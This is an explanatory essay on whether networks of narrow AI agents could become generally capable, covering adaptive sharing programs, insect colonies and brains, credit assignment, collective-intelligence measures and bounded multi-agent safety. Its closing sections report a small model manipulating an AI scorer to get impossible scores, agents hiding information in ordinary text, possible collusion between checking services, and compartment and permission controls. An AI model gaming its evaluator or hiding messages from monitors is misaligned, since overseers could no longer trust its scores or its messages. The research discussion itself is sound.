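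A fixed network determines which agents hear from which others, regardless of what they already know. In *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (August 2026), Colas, Perez and colleagues searched for programs that take this knowledge into account. At every step, such a program checks what each agent has made and tried, then selects which agents should receive which records of past combinations.

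Groups of ten simulated agents played Little Alchemy 2 for 150 steps. An agent could read at most 20 records per step and briefly use the items in them, but it kept only the items it made itself in its inventory. A group's score was the number of different items that at least one member had made.

Gemini 3.0 Flash, a language model, wrote the sharing programs. It began with five simple arrangements, including fixed pairs, pairs that visit one another and random links. Over 200 rounds, it proposed new programs or revised earlier ones. Colas and colleagues scored each program by running it in 30 simulated games, and they repeated the whole search five times.

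The simple arrangements led to between 66 and 70 items. The best programs from the five searches averaged 33% more than the best simple arrangement, and the top one reached 37% more, or about 96 items. One of the simple arrangements was no sharing at all, so the others gave these agents almost no advantage over working alone. Colas and colleagues also tried rings of neighbours (with and without shortcuts), clusters, nested groups and alternating periods of solitary work and sharing, and none came close to the best programs.

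The researchers then replayed the successful programs' schedules, with the same senders, recipients, timing and number of records, but chose the records at random. The average score fell from 88 to 67, so what agents shared seems to have mattered a great deal. But the test doesn't completely separate content from timing, because once different records had led agents to different discoveries, the old schedule no longer suited what they knew.

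The best programs used several methods:

- They favoured items that few agents had, or that often served as ingredients in other recipes.
- Some gave priority to recipes for which the recipient already had an ingredient but not the result, and kept track of what they had sent.
- Three of the five divided the agents into groups. One of these programs filled up to 16 of an agent's 20 records from its own group for the first 60% of the game, then cut that to 8 and left more room for other groups' discoveries.

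The last program resembles Derex and Boyd's design, with early separation followed by exchange, but the evidence that this pattern explains the gains is weak. Across about 1,000 programs, sharing recent discoveries predicted success best, with a correlation of 0.64. Colas and colleagues also report that good programs slightly reduced differences between agents early on and slightly increased them later, which they consider consistent with working apart and then sharing. If anything, working apart first should produce the largest differences early. Both correlations were also tiny, at −0.10 and 0.12.

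One of the best programs also warned agents about failed combinations that they had the ingredients to try. But programs that targeted failures in this way generally did worse, with a correlation of −0.54, perhaps because the warnings took up space that successful recipes could have used. The warnings therefore weren't necessarily the reason that program did well.

The programs kept an advantage under conditions that the search had not included. They led to 17% more items with six agents, 49% more with 20, and 16% more when language models replaced the simulated agents. The gain was 20% when each agent started with a different pair of the four basic elements, a little like a network of specialists.

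### How far the results transfer

These games resemble invention in that each discovery makes others possible, but they leave out much of what makes invention hard. Every recipe already exists in a fixed list, and players learn immediately whether a combination works. The simulated agents in the 2026 study also had nearly exact information about how many items each element could help make. Real researchers have to decide what to try, whether an ambiguous result is a success and whether it is worth pursuing. The experiments are good evidence that connections can speed up discovery among a fixed set of possibilities, but they provide little evidence about whether a network could keep finding new kinds of task to master.

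The sharing programs also needed access to every agent's records, which companies with private data might refuse to provide. But the programs were short pieces of code with no general ability, which is some evidence that a network can coordinate a search without a generally capable orchestrator. However, a general language model had to write the code and test it in thousands of simulated games. For a new kind of task, a network might have no simulator for this testing.

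All the players in these experiments could work on any path, whereas narrow agents could not. Suppose three agents in the potion task could use only A ingredients and three only B ingredients. They could all see one another's work without the group abandoning either path, because an A specialist couldn't switch to B. Specialisation would therefore partly replace isolation. But no agent could combine A3 with B3, so the network would find both halves of the best remedy without being able to make it. It would need a seventh agent that could use results from both paths.

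Choosing when groups should exchange results is also harder outside a game. Derex and Boyd opened the links halfway through, and the program that shifted towards other groups' discoveries did so after a set fraction of a known number of steps. Open-ended work has no such schedule, so a network would need another signal, such as a group going a long time without improving. Groups that exchange results too soon may all adopt the same early success, while those that wait too long waste effort on problems another group has already solved.

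For familiar tasks with a known best method, a network can link all its agents and spread that method, which helps coverage. To discover something new, groups of agents need to work apart long enough to develop different partial solutions, then exchange the ones others can use. The links between agents also need to change as the search proceeds.

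## Whether the network itself can learn new kinds of task

When a new law changes how a bank must report its loans, an accountant reads the law, takes a course and teaches the rest of the department. Firms and sciences adapt because their members are people, and each person can learn many jobs. This is the strongest objection to treating firms and sciences as evidence about networks of narrow agents. As with the collective brain, the success of general learners doesn't show that agents unable to learn outside their speciality could do the same.

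Insect colonies and brains are better comparisons, because their parts are much narrower than people. They seem to support opposite answers, since colonies do remarkable things but rarely anything new, while a human brain can learn almost anything.

### Colonies and brains

Hammond and colleagues' standard example of an emergent ability is the termite mound, which a colony can build but a single termite may not be able to. Feinerman and Korman (2017) explain in *Individual versus collective cognition in social insects* that each insect adds or removes material in response to what is already there, and that probably none has a plan of the finished nest. Ants carrying a large piece of food can also get around an obstacle that none of them has detected. When the load hits the obstacle, the group starts moving sideways towards its edge, although no ant has changed its behaviour.

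However, most colony abilities depend more on capable individuals. A foraging trail begins with one ant that finds food and navigates home by itself. When longhorn crazy ants carrying a heavy load lose their way, an ant that knows the direction takes hold and pulls, and the others go along with it. After about ten seconds that ant has lost its bearings too, and another informed ant takes over. Even nest building is a doubtful case of emergence, because a single queen may build a structure by following the same kind of rules. According to Feinerman and Korman, the most complex collective processes yet described in insects are simple compared with the neural circuits that let one ant find its way home.

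Ant colonies learn from success and failure in a limited way. In many species, ants strengthen a trail only if they found the food worthwhile, and the scent of an unused trail evaporates, so the colony can switch to a better source. This changes where the ants go without giving them new abilities. According to *An Exploration of the Social Brain Hypothesis in Insects*, many of these insects' social routines are innate. A colony can find a new route within hours, but it would probably need many generations of evolution to build a new kind of nest.

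A neuron is far narrower than an ant. It receives and sends signals, but it could not find food or escape a predator by itself. Yet brains made of neurons learn languages, algebra and chess. Feinerman and Korman point out that neurons stay in place, so the same pairs keep interacting and experience can strengthen or weaken their connections. Ants move around and usually can't recognise individual nestmates, so it is hard to see how a colony could strengthen the link between two particular ants.

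A network can perform different tasks when the weights on its links change. Suppose an artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the total reaches a threshold. With suitable weights it can detect that at least one of two signals is on, or that both are, but no weights let it detect that exactly one is on. Three such neurons can do this together: one detects that at least one signal is on, another detects that both are, and the third fires when the first is firing and the second is not. With different weights, the same three neurons could detect something else.

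The brain is therefore good evidence that narrow parts can make a general whole, provided that success and failure change the parts or the links between them. A network of agents could meet this condition more easily than a colony, because software agents can have fixed addresses and keep records of whom they worked with. But neurons' signals are so simple that almost any neuron can use another's output, whereas a chemistry agent can do little with the output of a tax agent. Brains also have the advantage of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, which shaped how they are wired and how they learn.

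It is less clear whether a group needs fixed links to adapt. In *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, the complexity researcher Ricard Solé calls ant colonies "liquid brains" because their members keep forming and breaking contacts. He notes that species with larger colonies tend to have more specialised and less intelligent members, though this may not hold for other kinds of group. *An AI Theory of Mind Will Enhance Our Collective Intelligence* (2024) describes it as an open question when liquid brains adapt better than solid ones, whose links are fixed.

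### Working out which agent deserves the credit

Suppose the client rejects the report on the retailer because its conclusion is wrong. The search agent may have missed some news, the document agent may have misread a filing, or the orchestrator may have asked for the wrong figures. Before the network can improve, it must work out which agent or link to change. This is an example of credit assignment, the problem of identifying which part to credit or blame for a joint result.

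One way around the problem is to judge whole networks and keep the best. Abram Demski's essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes how some researchers did this with early learning systems made of simple rules. They stopped trying to reward individual rules and evolved whole sets instead. But then one bad rule can make a set of otherwise good rules fail. Payments between the parts, as in Holland's bucket brigade, give each part its own score, but some rules accumulated payments by activating useful rules while contributing nothing themselves.

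Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, solves the problem that the bucket brigade was meant to solve. It works backwards from the final error to calculate how much a small change in each connection would have altered that error. This is possible because every step inside a neural network is a known mathematical function. When a network consists of agents that exchange text, use outside tools and belong to different companies, developers usually can't do this calculation and need cruder methods.

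The simplest way to train the network is to give every agent the same reward. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) considers a "Thinker" that proposes the reasoning and a "Solver" that writes the answer. If they share one reward, both receive the same signal even when one of them contributed nothing or made the result worse. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, show that a shared reward still pushes agents in the right direction on average, but each agent's updates are noisy because they also depend on random variation in what the other agents do.

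Rewarding only the agent whose output the network uses is worse, because it encourages agents to displace better ones. Suppose agent A's answers are worth 6 and agent B's are worth 8. If A learns to make its answers look more convincing and a router starts choosing A over B, A's reward rises from 0 to 6 while the network loses 2. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that this bias, the difference between the agent's gain and the network's, equals the reward the agent takes from its competitors, which is 8 in this example.

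A better way to assign credit to an agent is to estimate what would have happened without it, but the estimate depends on which other agents are present. Suppose a hospital's network earns 10 points for answering a question, which requires both a reading of a scan and the patient's records. Two agents can read scans and one can read records. Removing the records agent loses all 10 points, but removing either scan agent loses none, because the other can still read the scan. A network that dropped every agent with no credit would therefore drop both scan agents and could no longer answer the question.

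The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, avoids this by averaging an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could have joined. It gives the records agent 6.7 and each scan agent 1.7. However, the computation needed to calculate it exactly rises steeply with the number of agents, since 20 agents can form about a million groups.

These methods can speed up learning. When Ben-Gal and Tong trained nine agents together, the agents learned faster from a signal based on each agent's contribution than from a shared reward, and training tolerated a learning rate twice as high. But research on credit among several agents is at an early stage. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) reviews 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, and only six concern multiple agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* finds especially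 little work on crediting messages and the orchestrator's decisions, including whether to create a new agent. A network's success on an unfamiliar task would depend most on those decisions.

### Four ways to gain a new skill

The network in the earlier example must file returns for a tax based on a principle no country has used before. It could gain this skill in four ways, only some of which require a general learner.

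**Recombining members.** The network might handle a new kind of task by connecting existing agents, such as one that reads laws, one that does calculations and one that fills in forms. No agent has to learn anything, and a simple program could find the right chain by trial and error. A hundred agents can form 970,200 different chains of three, but the program needs at most 297 tests if it can tell after each step whether the result is right. Recombination fails if the task requires a skill that no agent has.

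The network could change which agents receive which outputs and how much weight they give them. A simple rule can make these changes, as it does in a neural network. But because each specialised agent can use only a few kinds of input, new links will mostly produce new combinations of the agents' existing skills.

**Retraining a member.** An agent that handles sales tax could learn the new tax from examples of correct returns. This takes a general learning method but not a generally capable agent. Developers train protein models and language models with much the same method, gradient descent, which is only a rule for adjusting numbers and cannot do either model's job. A general learning method can therefore be quite simple, but it still depends on someone to choose the examples and supply the correct answers.

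To make a new specialist, the network must detect that none of its agents can do the task, define the missing job and find a way to test candidates. Today a person or a general language model usually does this. In Economy of Minds, for example, a general model wrote the corrected versions of agents that had failed. Evolution shows that blind variation and selection can produce new specialists without a general learner, but this takes an enormous number of trials.

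### How two narrow parts learn to look ahead

The actor-critic systems that Hammond and colleagues cite are a small working example of parts that learn together. *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, by Barto, Sutton and Watkins, describes one from 1983 that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. Its only feedback was a failure signal when the pole tipped too far or the cart hit the end of its track. A fall usually follows a long series of pushes, and the signal alone doesn't show which push caused it.

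The system had two parts, each similar to a single neuron. The actor chose which way to push the cart. The critic never pushed anything, but it learned to predict how well things would go from each situation. After every push, the system calculated an error,

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),

where r is the payoff just received, V is the critic's prediction and γ is a number below one that makes distant payoffs count for less. The critic uses this error to correct its prediction. The actor can use it as a reward, becoming more likely to repeat a push if δ is positive.

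Suppose failure has a payoff of −1, everything else has a payoff of zero, and γ is 0.9. After enough falls, the critic rates a situation one step from failure at −1, two steps at −0.9, three steps at −0.81 and ten steps at about −0.39. If a push moves the cart from the ten-step situation to a safe one rated zero, δ is +0.39. The actor receives δ immediately as a reward, so it can learn to prevent a fall ten steps away using feedback on one step at a time. Without the critic, it would have no signal until the pole fell.

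In this case, two limited parts together gain an ability that neither has alone, although "planning" is a generous word for it. The system learns which situations are dangerous by failing many times, not by simulating possible futures. Its designers also chose the two roles and made the parts fit together. Konda and Tsitsiklis (1999) show that the features the critic uses in such systems should depend on how the actor is built, so an arbitrary pair of specialists might not work. The critic assigns credit across time, not among agents, so a larger network would still need a way to determine which of its members had helped.

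### How one agent can change the rest

The learners in a model of cultural evolution are equally simple. Each agent is a single artificial neuron with two inputs, each a mixture of the same two hidden signals. It has to find weights that separate the signals. At each step, it learns either from the inputs or from another agent's output.

Cox and Adams (2023), in *Shedding light on social learning*, made the task hard by adding a small flaw to the learning rule, so that most starting points led an isolated agent to a useless answer. They then started one agent at the correct answer and another at the useless one. When the agents learned from each other indiscriminately, both ended at the useless answer every time. Cox and Adams then multiplied the speed of learning by a factor they called "light",

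a(cos φ)^b,

where φ is the angle between the teacher's weights and the correct ones, and a and b set how strong and how selective the effect is. Agents now learned faster from better teachers, and both ended at the useless answer in only 1.6% of runs.

In *A Neural Network model of Cultural Evolution*, Cox and Adams (2026) replaced the useless answer with a correct one that was easy to find but, they assumed, less useful than the harder one. Of 100 isolated agents with random starting points, about 70 found the easy answer and 30 the harder one. They then put 99 agents at the easy answer and one pioneer at the harder one. The others drew the pioneer to the easy answer when there was no light, but all 99 moved to the harder one when the light was strong enough.

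The result is less surprising because the formula for light already contains the right answer. An agent at the easy answer has a φ of 90 degrees, so its light is zero and nobody learns from it. The 99 therefore had almost no influence on the pioneer or on one another. Cox and Adams suggest that light could stand for prestige, trust or science. But an agent network would need its own way to identify good teachers, which the agents that broke into Hugging Face lacked.

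A single agent with the right starting point can find either answer, so the model shows only how a population can spread a solution. Cox and Adams are still investigating whether interacting agents could learn something that no isolated agent could.

### Whether intelligence always grows socially

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that the next great advance will come from societies of people and AI agents, not from a single enormous mind. They think every earlier "intelligence explosion" came from a new kind of social group, not from better individual brains. Language let people build on knowledge that none of them could have reconstructed alone, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than their members. In their example, a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding their role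 in the wider economy.

Evans and colleagues also see social reasoning inside single models. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 simulate debates between different points of view while they work on a problem. Nobody trained them to do this, but rewarding models only for accurate answers makes such debates more common. Encouraging the debates also makes answers more accurate. The researchers imagine something similar on a larger scale, where an agent facing a hard problem would copy itself, give the copies different parts of the problem and combine their results.

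The scribe is the essay's best example of a narrow part, because his role was narrow and the system did more than he understood. But he could have learned another role, and other people could have redesigned the accounts when circumstances changed. The simulated debates take place within one general model, and an agent that can divide any hard problem among its copies is already general. The essay also predicts that progress will come from "multitudes of socially intelligent minds". So even if its history is right, the essay gives little support to the idea that narrow agents are enough for general capability.

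The network scientist Petter Holme replied on his blog that month, in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He admires Evans's work but finds the argument hollow, because groups can also make their members collectively stupid. He points to the falling returns on scientific effort as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't keep growing with numbers. He suggests that if collective intelligence and collective stupidity now balance, agents that start from human knowledge may get little further than people have.

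Falling returns are weak evidence for this, since the remaining scientific problems may be harder. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem also got further than people had. But Holme's main recommendation is sound. He thinks researchers should stop arguing from analogies with human society, and admits that he has just argued this way himself. Analogies with people, ants and neurons lead to different conclusions about agent networks, so the choice of analogy can determine the answer before anyone has tested a network.

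*From AGI to ASI*, from Google DeepMind, avoids the objection about general members because its agents are already general. It describes three ways AI systems might keep improving themselves. They could write better code and designs for their successors, build up reusable knowledge such as papers and tools, or divide their work and use the resources they save to specialise further. To illustrate the last, it notes that Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had had to grow his own food, but Einstein was also a general learner who happened to specialise.

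The report describes the specialisation in current groups of agents as "often superficial" and attributes many of their gains to working in parallel. It leaves open how much a group of identical models can gain from working together. It also warns that self-improvement could stall if systems can't evaluate their results quickly and accurately enough. A network of narrow agents would face the same problem, with less general knowledge for judging unfamiliar results.

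### Coverage without learning

A network can handle a wide range of known tasks even if nothing in it learns, as long as its developers have supplied the right agents and links. To adapt to tasks that no combination of its existing skills can handle, it must be able to modify its agents, add or remove agents, or change the links between them in response to results. It must also be able to evaluate those results well enough to determine what to change.

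No member has to be a general learner for this to work, but simple learning rules usually need many attempts. The pole-balancing system could drop the pole as often as it needed to, and a network that designs computer chips might learn the same way if it has a good simulator. But a company filing its first return under a new tax can't learn by submitting thousands of wrong ones. When mistakes have serious consequences or feedback is slow, a network of narrow agents will probably need a person or a general model that can understand the new task from a few examples.

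## Measuring and limiting what a network can do

A network that can change its agents and links is hard to test, because every change may create teams that nobody has tried. Even a fixed network of 20 agents can form 1,048,555 teams of two or more (2^20 combinations, minus the empty team and the 20 single agents). If each test took a minute, trying every team on one task would take about two years.

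The order in which agents work adds more possibilities. Three agents that each take one turn can work in six sequences, and 20 agents that each take at most one turn can form about 6.6 × 10^18. Agents can also swap tools or send work back and forth any number of times, so the number of possible exchanges is unlimited.

### Most teams add nothing

The problem is smaller than these numbers suggest. Suppose a task requires three particular agents. About 131,000 teams include all three, but all except one of those teams also include agents the task doesn't need. A tester who tried every pair and every trio would find the right team within 1,330 tests.

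That search would miss abilities that require four or more agents. The tester could also give the task to the whole network. If the agents coordinated perfectly and the whole network failed, no smaller team could succeed. But real agents often coordinate badly, so a smaller team may succeed where the whole network fails.

Adding copies of an agent often changes little. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) tested teams of up to 30 agents, using 13 models that anyone can download. Larger teams did steadily better when one correct attempt was enough. When the agents voted, the result settled on whichever answer the model gave most often, so adding agents didn't help if that answer was wrong.

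Access sets a firmer limit, because a network can't use information or tools that no member can reach. If no agent can obtain a bank's customer records, the network can't either, however it is arranged. To find this limit, a tester has to list everything the members can reach, including indirectly by writing a program or hiring a person.

The limit restricts the information each agent has, but agents may still draw new conclusions by combining what they have. One agent may have anonymous medical records that include postcodes and dates of birth, while another has a public register of names, addresses and dates of birth. Neither can tell alone who has which illness, but they might be able to by matching their records. Hammond and colleagues point to attacks of this kind, in which several actors with limited access piece together sensitive information.

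### One score for a whole group

A short test that predicted how well a group would do at other tasks would make it unnecessary to try them all. Such tests exist for individuals, because people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on most others. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for the same pattern in groups. In their first study, 40 groups of three people spent up to five hours solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources. Each group then played checkers against a computer.

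Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, with an average correlation of 0.28. A single factor accounted for 43% of the variance in scores, and the next factor for 18%. In a second study, of 152 groups with two to five members, the figures were 44% and 20%. Woolley and colleagues called the main factor *c*, for collective intelligence, by analogy with *g*, the general factor in individual intelligence.

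The 43% sounds larger than it is. If n tasks all have a correlation of r with one another, the first factor's share of the variance is

(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

The factor would explain 20% of the variance across five unrelated tasks and 42% if the tasks had an average correlation of 0.28. It therefore mostly reflects a modest average correlation.

More interestingly, *c* also predicted how well groups did on other tasks. In the first study, its correlation with performance at checkers was 0.52, compared with 0.18 for the members' average intelligence. In the second study, the final task was an architectural design problem. Intelligence predicted how well people did on it working alone, but the members' average intelligence did not significantly predict how well groups did. Groups with a high *c* tended to have members who were good at reading emotions from people's eyes, and to share speaking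 turns more equally.

Crede and Howardson (2017) disputed the result in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*. They re-examined six samples and concluded that the factor explained little of the variation on many tasks. They also suspected that some groups had made little effort, which would lower all their scores. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* that the data did not support the low-effort explanation.

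Two meta-analyses then reached different conclusions. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor, *c*. How members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) found that *c* had an average correlation of only 0.26 with performance on separate tasks, or about 7% of the variance. The members' average intelligence had an even weaker correlation, 0.06, although fewer studies had measured it.

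The bigger worry is that, according to Rowe and colleagues, every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors to reproduce the factor succeeded, while every independent attempt failed at least partly. The favourable meta-analysis doesn't settle this, because Woolley was one of its authors. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) have since fitted a more complicated model, with separate factors for collective memory, attention and reasoning, to data from 22 studies.

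Even a well-established *c* would describe only how groups differ from one another, so the best of 40 groups might still be unable to do algebra. The people in these studies could also attempt every task, unlike narrow agents. A network that answers tax questions well may just have a good tax agent, so its answers may not indicate how well it would do at chemistry.

Artificial groups don't seem to fall into a single ranking either. *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (2026) simulated groups of simple problem-solving agents on 30 tasks and found that the best arrangement depended on the task and the agents' limits. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) compared teams running eight language models on 25 wildfire tasks. The choice of model mattered, but larger models did not reliably make better teams.

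Researchers have therefore begun to test groups more directly. *Superminds Test* (2026) argues for giving agent societies structured tasks instead of judging them by how active they look. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) keeps the rest of a team fixed and measures how well one model collaborates, so researchers can attribute a failure to that model. In many of the failures, the model had already identified the problem. The test helps a developer choose team members, but a model that works well with one set of teammates may not work well with another.

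### Information that only the group has

Groups can also contain information that their members lack. Suppose two agents each toss a coin and win a prize if the coins match. One coin gives no information about whether they win, but the two together determine the result. Information theorists use the term synergy for information that two sources provide together but neither provides alone.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looks for synergy in groups of ten agents playing a guessing game. In each round, every agent chooses a whole number, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know how many others are playing. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

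The game is hard for agents that all behave alike. If the total is 20 too high and every agent lowers its number by five, the total falls by 50 and is 30 too low. If they all then raise their numbers by five, the total is 20 too high again. To reach the target, some agents have to keep their numbers while others change theirs.

One of Riedl's tests compares two ways of predicting the group's next error. Let V be the group's total error and X₁ to X₁₀ the individual agents' guesses. The score is

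S = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(X₁₀ now; V next)],

where I is mutual information, as in Tran and Kiela's argument about messages. A positive S means that the group's total predicts its future better than the separate contributions of its members can explain. If the total provides 0.5 bits of information and each guess provides 0.03, S is 0.2. If each guess provides 0.08 bits, S is −0.3. A negative score doesn't rule out synergy, however, because the ten guesses may contain the same information, which the sum counts ten times. Riedl therefore also tested each pair of agents for synergy.

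The main experiment used 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents. A third of the groups received only the rules. In another third, each agent also had a persona, with an occupation, personality and values. In the rest, the agents had personas and were told to think about what other agents might do.

Riedl found synergy under all three sets of instructions when the groups were pooled. But only about 3.5% of groups passed the first test individually at the 5% significance level, which is no more than chance would produce. The test can therefore provide evidence of synergy across many groups, but it can't yet reliably show whether a particular network has it.

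Asking agents to consider the others led them to settle into more distinct roles. The guesses of any three agents also helped predict the group's next error, which they had not done under the other instructions. But three agents' guesses predicted it little better than those of the best two among them, so the agents seem to have followed a shared pattern instead of forming more complicated combinations.

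Success rates did not differ significantly between the three sets of instructions. Neither synergy nor redundancy, the information that agents had in common, predicted success on its own. Groups did better when they had both, perhaps because agents need to agree on a direction as well as contribute different things. Three other large models gave similar results, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama model mostly failed to coordinate.

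Riedl used only one task and did not compare groups with single agents. More fundamentally, synergy measures coordination rather than the range of tasks a network can do. A network could cover thousands of tasks with no synergy by sending each question to the right specialist, and a group with high synergy may only be able to guess numbers.

### Why averages overstate generality

Researchers usually measure breadth with an average, which can hide large gaps. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed scoring AI systems on ten abilities, such as reasoning, memory and vision, and averaging the results. A system that matched a well-educated adult would score 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 58%.

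Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. Fourati replaces it with a family of averages,

M = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p)/n)^(1/p),

where s₁ to s_n are the scores and p sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, M is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which appeared earlier as a measure of a team's competence.

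Suppose a network scores 80 in half of its domains and 20 in the other half. Its ordinary average is 50, its geometric mean is 40 and its harmonic mean is 32. A network that scores 50 in every domain gets 50 by all three measures. Fourati averages the generalized mean M over all exponents p from −1 (the harmonic mean) to 1 (the ordinary average), which reduces GPT-5's score from 58% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. Both models are now old, but an ordinary average can hide weak domains in any system.

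The exact scores depend heavily on how the formula treats zeros. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, which would make its geometric mean zero too, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing the zero with 1% instead would raise the mean to about 39%.

A score of zero in one domain may also matter less for a network than for a single model, because a developer might fix it by adding one specialist. But separate domain scores, however they are averaged, don't measure how well a network handles work that crosses domains. A network could score 90 in law and 90 in medicine and still fail at medical negligence cases because its legal and medical agents can't use each other's findings. A test of generality therefore needs tasks that combine domains.

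### Recognising general capability in a network

Tomašev and colleagues suggest several signs that a network has become generally capable. The table lists the main ones, with the data each would require and a way it could mislead.

| Sign | Data required | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The network routinely completes tasks that no member can complete alone | Repeated attempts by the network and by every member, with comparable tools and time | A member might succeed alone with more time or better instructions |
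| It does this across a wide range of cognitive domains | Results for each domain, and records of which agents did the work | One general model may supply most of the breadth |
| Some agents form stable, dense clusters of exchange | Records of which agents exchanged messages, how much and for how long | Heavy traffic may be routine, such as payments |

To check for the first sign, testers need to try each agent many times and outside its usual role. An agent that completes a task 10% of the time will fail most single tests, but it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. A tester who tried each agent only once could easily mistake the task for one that only the network can do.

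For the second sign, Tomašev and colleagues don't specify how many domains are enough. The tests should also include kinds of task the developers did not plan for, since a fixed list can measure only coverage of the tasks on it. Removing one agent at a time would help show whether the breadth comes from the network or from one general agent within it.

Tomašev and colleagues call the dense clusters "intelligence cores". They are harder to find among agents than among people, because agents can disappear, restart, copy themselves or create sub-agents. A cluster might last for months while its members change every hour. Density may also be the wrong thing to look for, since partially connected groups got furthest in Derex and Boyd's potion experiment.

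Tomašev and colleagues also recommend tracking trends, such as how complex a task the best teams can complete and how often new collaborations produce new abilities. A sudden rise could be informative even if nobody agrees on a threshold for general capability.

Much of this data may be unavailable when a network spans several companies. Hammond and colleagues note that outsiders, and even other model providers, may lack the information about deployed agents needed to measure emergence. They wrote in early 2025 that, as far as they knew, developers tested the security of leading models only one system at a time.

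### Whether narrow parts make a safer whole

Drexler's proposal for Comprehensive AI Services was partly a safety argument. Because each service would have limited resources and time, people could have very capable AI without building an agent that pursues long-term goals of its own. A service that designs a bridge, for example, needs no goals that last beyond the design. Separate services could also check one another's work.

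Hyland and colleagues make a similar case for what they call bounded multi-agent systems. They argue that engineers can check a narrow agent against a short specification of what it may receive, return and use. Engineers can also record or interrupt the messages between agents, whereas it is still hard to interpret what happens inside a large model. These records may help engineers trace a fault to one agent or link and repair it without replacing everything else.

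Hyland and colleagues also want to divide the knowledge and authority needed to cause harm among different agents. One agent could know how to do something dangerous but have no authority to act, while another could act only on plans that a third had approved. They accept that such a system would have less general capability for the same computing power, but think the added control is worth it.

Hammond and colleagues reply that an agent may be safe only because it lacks something that another agent can supply. Their examples are the chemistry systems and the security-hole experiment described earlier. They also think that combined agents could behave as if they had a goal that none of them has individually. In a hypothetical example, one moderation program on a social network increases engagement while another removes posts that users dislike. Together they could push users' political views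 in one direction, although nobody programmed either to do so. They describe present understanding of how such goals might emerge as rudimentary.

Another objection to Drexler is that services meant to check one another might collude. Drexler has argued that developers can prevent this by restricting communication and by giving the services different designs, training data and objectives. Hammond and colleagues answer that few researchers have tested whether such safeguards work.

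In a small experiment that illustrates the problem, they trained a small language model on 120 invented documents that mentioned ways to manipulate other models, then asked it to write film reviews that would score as high as possible. When told that another model would do the scoring, it tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases, sometimes obtaining a score of 1,000 on a scale from 0 to 10. It never tried this when told that a person would do the scoring. The experiment shows that a model may attack its checker without instructions to do so, but it doesn't show that ordinary models often would, because the researchers had supplied the trick in training.

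Hyland and colleagues accept some of the objections. A group of simple agents may behave unpredictably, and narrow agents alone may not be enough for some work, such as open-ended research. They would use general agents or people only where a task requires them. Once a general agent had found a solution, developers could turn it into a narrow, reusable skill and measure how reliably that skill works. The network could then adapt while using general agents sparingly.

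They also argue that people can inspect messages between agents more easily than the internal workings of one large model. This is true only if the messages mean what they appear to mean, and Hammond and colleagues cite research in which AI agents hid information in ordinary-looking text.

Tomašev and colleagues disagree with Hyland and colleagues less than it first appears. Tomašev's group warns that general capability could emerge unnoticed, but also thinks a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can set the rules by which agents interact. The group worries most about networks that nobody designed, and Hyland's group agrees that many agents are already coming together without designed limits.

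Limiting what a network can do therefore depends mostly on who controls the links between its agents. A hospital that owns every agent in its network can decide which ones may communicate. On the open internet, each company can limit its own agents, but no company controls what they can do together with everyone else's.

### Interfaces, permissions and insulated markets

Hyland and colleagues recommend that no single agent should have all three of these permissions: to access private data, to read untrusted web pages and to send messages to the outside world. But dividing the permissions among three agents achieves little if the agents can pass any text to one another. The network could still do all three, and a malicious instruction on a web page could travel from one agent to the next.

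Permissions therefore need to be combined with interfaces that limit what agents can exchange. For example, an agent with access to private records might answer other agents only with "yes" or "no", so that each answer would reveal at most one bit of information. The number of questions would also need a limit, since 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one person among a million.

Tomašev and colleagues would tie each agent's permissions to a registered role, such as "data analyst", and divide a market of agents into compartments. An agent that runs code would have to go through a monitored gateway to contact one that holds data. Dividing 20 agents into two separate compartments of ten reduces the number of possible teams from over a million to 2,026.

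The teams lost in this reduction include those that combine skills from both sides. In the capability model, such combinations can make up nearly all of what a joined network can do. Compartments limit useful combinations in the same way that they limit dangerous ones. To let through only the useful ones, a gateway needs some way to tell them from the dangerous ones.

Tomašev and colleagues propose insulating the whole market from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data through approved channels, and people would check actions such as payments before they took effect. Complete insulation would be safest, but agents that can't affect the outside world have little economic value. Because every useful channel is also a possible way out, Tomašev and colleagues call this tension the leakage problem.

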